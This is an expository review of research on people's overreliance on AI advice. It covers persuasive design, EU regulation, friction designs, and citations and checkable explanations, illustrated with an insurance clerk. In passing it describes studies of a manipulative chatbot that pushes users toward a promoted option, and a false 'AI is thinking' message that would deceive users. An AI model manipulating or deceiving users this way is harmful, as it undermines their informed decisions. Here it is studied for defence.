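Hours of use can't show whether someone is addicted. Addiction usually implies that someone has lost control and continues despite harm, whereas a heavy user may just find the product useful. Loneliness could explain both heavy use and a high score on an addiction questionnaire. Grady is right to distinguish addiction from engagement, but the lack of a recognised diagnosis doesn't show that nobody has lost control. His point about social media is also weak evidence about companion chatbots, which are newer and work differently.

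Scrutiny doesn't depend much on the answer. Someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot at night may still argue with every reply.

### How much evidence concerns scrutiny

Companies can easily measure whether a feature increases use, and researchers have done so for appeals to stay. To measure whether a feature affects how carefully users examine AI explanations, they would have to give it to randomly chosen users for several weeks and compare how many planted errors users with and without it caught. Nobody appears to have done this for notifications, streaks, variable rewards or appeals to stay.

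The evidence on warmth and memory is indirect. Kran and colleagues cite studies in which human-like features increased trust and made people more likely to follow recommendations. That could mean more overreliance or less underreliance, depending on whether the recommendations were right. The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues is also inconclusive. Participants followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with a claim to human experience and 77.0% of those that came with flattery, but no group received the same suggestions without either. Participants who trusted AI more followed more suggestions, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.22) and the researchers measured trust only afterwards.

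People may not need much encouragement to accept advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation.

More use can also do harm even if people scrutinize answers as much as before. Someone who accepts half of the wrong answers they see will accept one a week if they see two. If reminders double their use and they see four, they will accept two, although their rate of overreliance is still 50%. Current evidence supports this concern more strongly than any claim that notifications or streaks make people careless.

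### Explainable persuasion

One response is to tell users which technique a product is using on them. Cemiloglu and colleagues call this explainable persuasion and define it as being open about attempts to persuade users, so that they can notice how a design may affect them and decide whether to accept it. They base its contents on the persuasion knowledge model, a theory of how people respond when they realise someone is trying to persuade them.

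The main example is auto-spin, which keeps an online slot machine playing without further clicks. The same five-part explanation could accompany the clerk's evening reminder.

| Part of the explanation | Auto-spin | A claims tool's evening reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Reduces the effort of playing | Prompts the clerk when they are away from work |
| Purpose | Makes play easier | Gets the clerk to open the product more often |
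| Psychological effect | May interfere with impulse control and decisions | May encourage quick decisions in spare moments |
| User's goal | More control over time and money | Enough time for each claim |
| What the user can do | Turn auto-spin off or limit its time | Turn off reminders outside working hours |

The timing of an explanation also matters. Cemiloglu and colleagues imagine a gambler called Alex who has used auto-spin for an hour and lost £300, five times the usual loss for a night. Alex wants to stop but believes the machine is due to pay out. An explanation shown when Alex's losses or playing time passed a certain level would probably seem more relevant than one shown when Alex opened the account. A message after the session might do more to help Alex reflect, but it would come too late to prevent that session's losses.

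Companies have a reason to resist disclosing a technique, because disclosure may weaken it. They also have an incentive to describe it favorably. The stated purpose of auto-spin is to make play easier, but more spins can also bring the operator more revenue, and a gambler would want to know that. One of the paper's three authors worked for Kindred Group, a gambling company.

Cemiloglu and colleagues proposed these explanations but did not test them. They acknowledge that users may ignore the explanations or lose interest once they think they know what's in them. The closest test is probably the barking dog warnings, which identified the chatbot's tactic as the chatbot used it. The warnings changed some decisions, but they came from an independent monitor, and a company explaining its own tactics might be less blunt.

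### European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025. Because of these thresholds, a usage streak or a message that makes users feel guilty for leaving would rarely break the rule on its own.

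Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It covers services that publish users' content, such as social networks, but probably not private conversations with a chatbot. It also excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already cover. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that a short-video platform's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, broke the Act, according to a Chinese newspaper report (张, 2026, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*). Guidelines under the Act recommend turning off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default for children (*Digital Regulation*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke).

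On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on dark patterns and addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Commission's recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

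Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A blacklist would name designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The law would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

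*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could therefore apply to a message that keeps someone in a chat, even if they buy nothing.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would give users an off switch for addictive features and ban loot boxes (randomised purchases in games) for minors. Before publication, 张 reported that a draft listed autoplay, streak rewards and notifications unrelated to the user's activity, and would also let people switch off features in which an AI simulates a relationship to prolong use. An off switch helps only people who look for it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises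 Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users.

These rules could reduce manipulation, but they don't require anyone to make AI answers easier to examine. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Awareness is a modest aim, because people often give in to influences they recognise. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling car claims, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the clerk's tool. The Digital Fairness Act wouldn't either, because the vendor sells the tool to an insurer, not a consumer.

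## Delays, questions and other designs that interrupt acceptance

An insurer could also add friction to its claims tool, so that accepting an answer takes clerks a little more time or thought. Friction that makes people think before they accept is called cognitive forcing. Doctors already use it through checklists, pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, and questions that make them rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does. The study was among the first to test similar steps with AI advice.

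### Five kinds of friction

A forced wait can come before the AI's answer or after it. If the screen shows only the claim for 30 seconds, the clerk can look at the photographs and form an opinion before seeing "Pay". If the answer appears immediately but the Accept button stays inactive for 10 seconds, the clerk has time to read the factors. However, the clerk could spend the wait looking at a phone instead.

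With help on request, the interface hides both the answer and the explanation until the clerk clicks a button. People may pay more attention to advice they have chosen to see. But if the interface hides only the explanation, the clerk can accept the answer without opening the explanation.

Some designs ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer, so the answer can't anchor that first decision. A clerk who chose "refuse" and then sees that the AI's answer is "pay" may want to know why, but a clerk whose decision matches the AI's has less reason to read the explanation.

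An interface can also replace a statement with a question. Instead of "The repair estimate is within the usual range", the screen might display "What is the usual range for this repair?" A clerk has to look up the range to answer, but could accept the statement without checking it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it stated causes.

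A partial explanation leaves out a step that the user must supply. For example, the screen might show the repair estimate beside ten recent estimates for similar damage and leave the clerk to decide whether it looks normal. A clerk who works out this last step has probably read the rest of the explanation, but also has less information to work with.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that designs that withhold the AI's recommendation at first make people consider their options, but still explain only the option the AI chose. If the AI recommends paying a claim, a clerk who is inclined to refuse it sees reasons to pay but gets no help in assessing the reasons to refuse.

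### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed pictures of meals to 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing each from a list of about ten. The simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

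The experiment compared six designs:

- With no AI, participants saw only the picture and the two lists.
- The first simple design showed the ingredients the AI had recognised and its top four replacements, with the carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.
- The second simple design added the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain.
- The on-demand design hid the suggestion and explanation until participants clicked a button.
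- The update design had participants make both choices alone, then showed them the AI's suggestion and explanation and let them change their minds.
- The wait design displayed "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared.

Each participant used two designs, drawn at random from these six and three exploratory ones. Each design had 12 scored meals, and the AI was wrong about three of them. Participants earned $2.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each batch earned a $3 bonus.

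| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Overreliance | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient for meals the AI got wrong. But people using these designs still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether waiting, asking or deciding first works best.

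The calculated row shows what happened to acceptance of correct answers, since choosing the right ingredient meant agreeing with the AI whenever it was right. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, so:

share right overall = 0.75 × share right when the AI was right + 0.25 × share right when the AI was wrong

This gives (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% for the simple explanations and 67% for the forcing designs, so underreliance rose from about 28% to 33%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the forcing designs reduced reliance on correct answers.

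The two changes almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. People with forcing still distinguished better between right and wrong advice. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 8 points to 19.

Forcing improves decisions overall only if the AI is wrong often enough. It raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, the gain and the loss would balance when the AI was right about 79% of the time (19/24). With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages, so the true break-even point could differ noticeably from 79%.

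The benefit was also smaller for the whole task, which involved choosing both an ingredient to remove and its replacement. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people followed it completely in 30% of cases with simple explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They chose the best swap in 3% of cases with simple explanations and 9% with forcing.

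On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also gave the forcing designs lower scores for trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They preferred either kind of AI help to working alone, which scored 3.13.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most helpful designs least. That conclusion relies heavily on correlations showing that trust and preference were lower where people did better on the meals the AI got wrong. But someone who catches the AI removing the wrong ingredient has good reason to trust it less, so some of the lower ratings may reflect successful checking rather than dislike of the designs.

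### Need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues also used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking. They split participants into two groups at the median score.

| | High, simple | High, forcing | Low, simple | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Overreliance | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
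| Right when the AI was right (calculated) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 50% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would use it often (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

With simple explanations, people who enjoy thinking accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than people who don't. But people who don't enjoy thinking were no better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On those meals, 38% of their choices were mistakes of their own, compared with 16% for people who enjoy thinking, so their lower acceptance doesn't show that they checked more carefully.

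Forcing widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers from 8 points to 24 for people high in need for cognition, and from 7 to 13 for people low in it. The researchers worry that such designs mostly help people who already do well. However, they analysed each half of the sample separately, and an effect can be significant in one half but not the other even when both benefit about equally. On the simplest measure, how often people found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, the two halves gained 21 and 17 points.

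Trust and preference fell only among people high in need for cognition, even though they might be expected to mind extra thinking the least. Perhaps they were already thinking about the meals and found the interruption unnecessary.

Need for cognition doesn't always matter. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people with high and low need for cognition. They also describe two studies by Millecamp and colleagues on music recommendations. Need for cognition affected how people responded to explanations in the first study, where users had to open them, but not in the second, where they were always visible.

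That would make sense if the trait mainly affects who bothers to ask. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) found that people low in need for cognition seldom requested help offered on demand, while people high in it were more than twice as eager to see it. An insurer that put explanations behind a request button might therefore reach only the clerks who were already curious.

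### Partial explanations

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on leaving out part of an explanation. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a set of points joined by lines labelled with their lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

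People given partial explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people given none, but more than people given full explanations. People high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations and performed better.

In the first task, a full explanation can greatly reduce the checking a user has to do. Suppose an AI suggests a route with legs of 4 and 5 when one with legs of 3 and 4 is available. A screen that shows both totals, 9 and 7, makes the mistake obvious. If the screen leaves the totals blank, the user has to add the numbers, and some users won't bother. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account that people check more when checking takes less effort.

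The paper recommends partial explanations for work such as medical diagnosis, where overreliance is dangerous. But if a full explanation reduces overreliance further, a hospital would need another reason to withhold part of it. Doctors might learn more by supplying the missing step. A full explanation of a diagnosis may also be harder to check than the length of a path, so it might reassure doctors without exposing mistakes. The two experiments don't test either possibility.

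### Questions about an AI's plan

Friction is harder to design for language models because users may have to judge a long draft or a series of steps rather than a single answer. Some tools list the AI's planned steps before it starts, but users can approve a sensible-looking plan as carelessly as any other answer.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about AI-generated plans with 214 people. Participants worked on writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and participants decided whether the draft was ready to use. Before deciding, three of the four groups answered short questions about the plan. One group had to identify assumptions behind it, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third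 answered both kinds of question.

Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both these and "what if" questions may have been no help or even harmful. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, though, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective kind.

For an insurance clerk, an assumption question might be "What must be true for this payment to be correct?" One answer could be that the damage happened after the policy began, which the clerk can check. To answer "What if the repair cost were higher?", the clerk would have to imagine a different claim. This difference may explain why assumption questions worked better, although a writing plan has more hidden assumptions than a routine car claim.

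Requiring more effort from people doesn't reliably improve their judgement. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a warning about a manipulative chatbot helped when people could dismiss it, but had no clear benefit when they had to type a reply. When the chatbot promoted one named option over another, the people who had to reply chose the promoted option more often than any other group, and none of them flagged the message as manipulative.

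The researchers suggest that writing the reply may have used up attention people needed for the chatbot's message, or that people asked to explain themselves may have come up with reasons to do what they already wanted. They call both ideas untested, and they did not measure attention or mental load. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Still, they cite another disappointing finding from earlier research, in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI.

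### Interrupting only some decisions

Friction takes time and makes people reject more correct answers, so it may be worthwhile only on some decisions. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the fall in overreliance, and L the loss from accepting a wrong answer. Let u be the rise in underreliance, K the loss from rejecting a right answer, and t the value of the time that friction takes. Friction is worthwhile when:

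p × d × L > t + (1 − p) × u × K

Suppose a 30-second wait affected insurance clerks as the forcing designs affected people in the meal experiment, so that clerks rejected the AI's wrong recommendations to pay 16 percentage points more often (d = 0.16) and its correct ones 5 points more often (u = 0.05). The wait costs 20 cents in clerk time, and rejecting a valid claim costs $50. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a bad payment loses $2,000, the wait saves an average of $64 per claim and costs $2.20. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the wait saves $6.40 and costs $2.65. But if a bad payment loses only $50, the wait costs more than it saves at either error rate.

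An insurer could therefore interrupt clerks only on large claims and on claims where the AI is unsure. The second condition works only if the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong. If the AI is overconfident, clerks could rush through the mistakes that the insurer most wants them to catch.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried adapting to the user instead. Participants answered school science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosis questions. For each of 30 problems, they decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

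When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust in it predicted whether they switched to its diagnosis. They switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust may not have caused these differences, since a doctor who generally trusts the AI may also know less about the illness.

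The researchers then changed the screen according to the latest trust rating. After a rating of 4 or lower, the AI gave reasons to believe its answer. After a rating of 9 or 10, it gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. In the high-trust cases, these counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10 to 23% and improved accuracy by 8 to 20% compared with no intervention. In the low-trust cases, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13 to 31%.

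Showing counter-explanations every time worked less well. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse in the high-trust cases than people who never did. Users may have stopped reading them because they appeared with both right and wrong answers.

The researchers also tested two delays with the science questions. A ten-second pause after the AI's answer, added when trust was high, reduced overreliance. Showing the message "The AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the answer, when trust was low, did not reduce mistakes. Participants had already made their own decision, so they had little left to think about. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people could study the picture while they waited. The message was also false, because the AI was doing no extra reasoning, so a product that used it would deceive its users.

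These groups were small, with 30 people in each group answering science questions and 20 in each group of doctors. The change to the screen may also have altered people's trust, which would weaken the comparison. If a counter-explanation lowered someone's trust rating to 7, that person's next decision no longer counted as high-trust, so the high-trust cases in different groups may have come from different kinds of people. Srinivasan and Thomason also found smaller improvements in almost all their comparisons when they counted every disagreement with the AI.

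This design would be hard to use in a real product. Few users would rate their trust after every answer, and a clerk using a claims tool can't find out immediately whether a payment was right. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour but could not do it accurately enough.

For their 2026 experiments, Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train software to choose what kind of help to give people making decisions. They trained it on the decisions of 142 earlier participants, who had chosen suitable exercise for people. One version was rewarded for accurate decisions and another for human learning. Before each decision, the software chose a form of help based on how certain the AI was, how much the person probably knew, and their need for cognition. The forms of help included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help on request.

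In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people who used the version trained for accuracy made significantly more correct decisions than those with any other kind of help. They also did better than people working alone or the AI alone, which earlier teams of people and AI had rarely done.

Training the software to help people learn was less successful. This version taught people more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they were low in need for cognition. Improving people's immediate decisions may therefore be easier than making them better at catching errors on their own. The method also needs a record of which decisions turned out to be right.

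### The case against friction

The meal experiment provides some evidence that friction does not reduce overreliance just by making people doubt all of the AI's advice. Overreliance fell by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. If people had become a quarter less willing to accept any advice, they would have accepted about 54% of the right answers, but they accepted about 67%. General doubt could still arise in other settings. For example, a clerk who has to wait before every claim may take the wait as a sign that the AI is unreliable.

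They might also have ignored the AI, especially when they had to ask for its help. Suppose some of them did so and performed like people with no AI, while the others behaved like people with simple explanations. About 46% would have had to ignore the AI for the group to be right 27% of the time when the AI was wrong. The group would then have been right about 57% of the time when the AI was right, again well below the actual 67%. So people seem to have become somewhat better at judging the advice. We can't tell whether every design has this effect, because many experiments on friction report only what happens when the AI is wrong or misleading.

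People may also learn to get past friction without thinking. A clerk can type "ok" into a box meant for a reason, or make a careless first decision just to see the AI's answer. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, warn that excessive friction can cause frustration and habituation. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse, and mentions physicians who grow tired of alerts.

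Short experiments can't show whether these designs keep working, and no study appears to have followed people using any of them for weeks and counted the errors they caught. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which overreliance on an AI's recommendations grew with repeated use, even when people used the AI in short sessions spread over a longer period. Tiredness in a long session is therefore not the only cause. To keep working after the first day, a friction design would have to counter this trend as well as people's growing familiarity with the design.

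Interrupting people rarely and in different ways would probably slow this down. It would also limit the harm in urgent work, where La Rosa and Beretta think delays and similar steps may be useless or counterproductive. For example, a doctor treating a patient who has stopped breathing shouldn't have to wait for a button to become active.

Friction could also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to pressure them or limit their freedom. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unrequested advice can provoke reactance when it contradicts what someone already thinks. Asking people to decide first may increase the risk, because it gives them an opinion to defend. Giving help only on request should reduce this risk, but people who dislike effortful thinking may never ask for it.

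Annoyed users may stop using the tool. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because participants are paid to finish. Clerks can't easily abandon a tool that their employer requires, although they can find shortcuts. Someone using a free chatbot at home can switch to another in seconds, so a company that adds friction when its competitors don't might lose users to them without making anyone more careful.

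Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid friction. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes seamless design as a long-standing trend, with examples such as Amazon's one-click ordering and shops without checkouts. It also lists products that interrupt people, such as Tesla's Autosteer, which requires drivers to hold the wheel, and the social network X, which has asked users to read an article before posting it. The paper also counts the note under ChatGPT's input box, which tells people to verify information, as friction. But that note doesn't delay anyone or require an action, so users can ignore it.

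The loss in satisfaction may be smaller than companies fear. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs lowered people's wish to use the system by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and people still preferred a system with forcing to having no AI. Ratings can also mislead companies about what helps. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from active teaching.

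An insurer has more reason than the vendor of its claims tool to accept some complaints from clerks, because the insurer pays for the mistakes. If it chooses a tool by how much clerks like it, the vendor has good reason to remove the pauses. If it also tests the tool with planted errors and valid claims, and counts how many of each the clerks reject, a vendor can show that a slower product is worth buying.

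## Explanations built to be checked

An insurer could also leave the Accept button unchanged and make the AI's reasons easier to check. If the screen shows only "The photographs match the description", the clerk can't see what the AI compared. If it instead showed the customer's words, "scraped the rear left door", beside a photograph with the damage circled, the clerk could make the comparison in a couple of seconds. The clerk would see the mistake if the circle were around a dented front wing.

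The circled photograph gives the clerk something to compare with the world, and it looks different when the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why the difference matters. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, a the share of wrong answers whose explanations contain a visible fault, and b the share of right answers whose explanations contain one. When a clerk sees a fault:

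chance that the answer is wrong = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the AI is wrong about 20% of claims, and a clerk can see faults in 80% of its explanations for wrong answers and 5% of those for right ones. A clerk who sees a fault should put the chance of an error at 80%, and one who looks and finds none should put it at 5%. If faults were equally common in both kinds of explanation, the chance would stay at 20% however carefully the clerk looked.

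*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for a single decision, being able to verify the AI's answer matters more than faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the AI's process. The AI may have recommended payment for some other reason, but the clerk can still check the claim against the circled photograph. A faithful explanation that takes too long to verify is less useful, though it may help people learn over time what the AI is good at. The maze route that turned blue after hitting a wall is close to the ideal, and nobody followed it to a wrong answer. Most explanations of a language model's answers are much harder to check.

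### Sources and contradictions

Designers often add links to sources to try to make AI explanations checkable. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

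| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a checkable explanation should. When an answer had both an explanation and sources, people accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate as when it had neither.

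In the top row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. The wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. Overreliance would probably be lower with ordinary questions, but even with sources, people did only slightly better than chance.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked a link, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't. The sources were generally accurate and relevant, yet people who opened them still accepted most of the wrong answers. Readers who follow a link to a whole web page still have to find the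 relevant sentence themselves.

Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 when nothing was added). Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Links are a poor guide to credibility, because *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots' citation rates did not match their accuracy.

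Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident, so something else about those three questions could explain part of the difference.

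In this experiment, only explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. But with half the answers wrong and contradictions in a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers, finding no contradiction would lower the chance of an error only from 50% to about 43%.

People check sources somewhat more when they don't have to leave the page. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over references more often than they clicked them (about 22% versus 12% for ChatGPT). Both rates were below 25% for every chatbot, while satisfaction was mostly above 4.0. Designers could therefore show the relevant passage when someone hovers over a reference. This would help less when no published source settles the question. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026)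 notes that much of the research uses general-knowledge questions, but everyday users often ask about their own circumstances.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise alternative to source links for researchers who use a chatbot to read scientific papers. It splits both the chatbot's answer and the papers into separate claims, then matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim from a paper and its evidence. Red cards list relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't reveal.

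Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two language-model drafts about Mars exploration, each about 300 words long. They used PaperTrail for one draft. For the other, they used an interface that showed the source passage when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
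| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept just as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that learning an unfamiliar interface took attention away from the writing. Participants found PaperTrail less usable, and one called it "cluttered" on a small laptop screen. But they reported almost the same mental workload with both interfaces, which counts against this explanation.

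Another possibility is that PaperTrail made people doubt the language model while making the system as a whole seem more trustworthy. The study can't test this because its questionnaire asked only about the model. The researchers also suggest that some people trusted the model more because they could verify its claims, while others trusted it less because they saw its errors. Averaging would then have hidden the effects on their editing. If so, trust ratings should have varied more with PaperTrail, but the standard deviations were nearly identical (1.24 and 1.22). The amount of editing did vary more (0.29 compared with 0.21).

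The researchers' remaining explanations concern effort and feedback. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, new answers took around 90 seconds to appear, and nobody told them whether their edits had improved the draft. More than half mentioned the lack of time. One participant didn't believe everything in the draft but thought it "close enough to complete the task at hand". Effort is the most convincing explanation, because correcting a text takes much longer than doubting it.

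The way the study measured reliance may also have hidden a benefit:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The formula ignores common words such as "the". If a draft has 200 other words, correcting one false number lowers the score by 0.005, while restyling half the text lowers it by 0.5. A participant who checked every claim and found them all correct would score 1, the same as someone who read nothing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much people edited, not the quality of the edits, so PaperTrail could have helped people correct more errors without changing the score, or it could just as easily have made no difference. With 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in editing.

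*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to figures that a chatbot calculates from website data. In its example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of visitors leave between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay. Hovering over the figure shows the steps used to calculate it. The system selected visitors from South Africa on mobile devices, found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second percentage from the first. A manager who can't read code can see that the figure is a share of all the selected visitors, not just of those who added an item.

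Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, every claim was right, and people rated claims as more accurate with these steps than with no explanation. In the second, they planted errors in some claims, and people rated the wrong claims as less accurate with the steps than with code or no explanation. They see the two results together as the pattern that appropriate reliance requires.

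The second result is the stronger evidence. If an experiment includes only correct claims, higher ratings could mean either that people checked the claims or that the citations looked reassuring. Participants also rated accuracy without having to act on the claims, and the PaperTrail study showed that people can become more doubtful without changing what they do.

### Talking to an explanation

Some designers let people question an AI about its reasons instead of giving everyone the same explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this on 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, saw the AI's prediction and then decided again. The AI was right 70% of the time.

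One group saw only the prediction. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the factors that most influenced the prediction and the smallest change that would have reversed it. Two groups got the same explanations by choosing questions in a chat, and for one of these groups, the chat also related the explanations to the factors each person had considered important. The last group could type any question to a chatbot powered by a language model.

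| | Average time | Began wrong, switched when the AI was right | Began right, held firm when the AI was wrong | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 min | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with set questions | 52 min | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat that used people's own factors | 45 min | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 62 min | 48% | 11% | 63% |

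According to the paper's summary, conversation can improve understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ reliably between the dashboard and the chats with set questions. A more objective test compared the three factors people considered most important with the AI's own ranking. The group with the language-model chat did worse on this test than any other group with explanations.

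As for trust, people who used the dashboard or the chats with set questions found the AI more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its prediction, but their general trust in it was no higher. The chats did no better than the dashboard.

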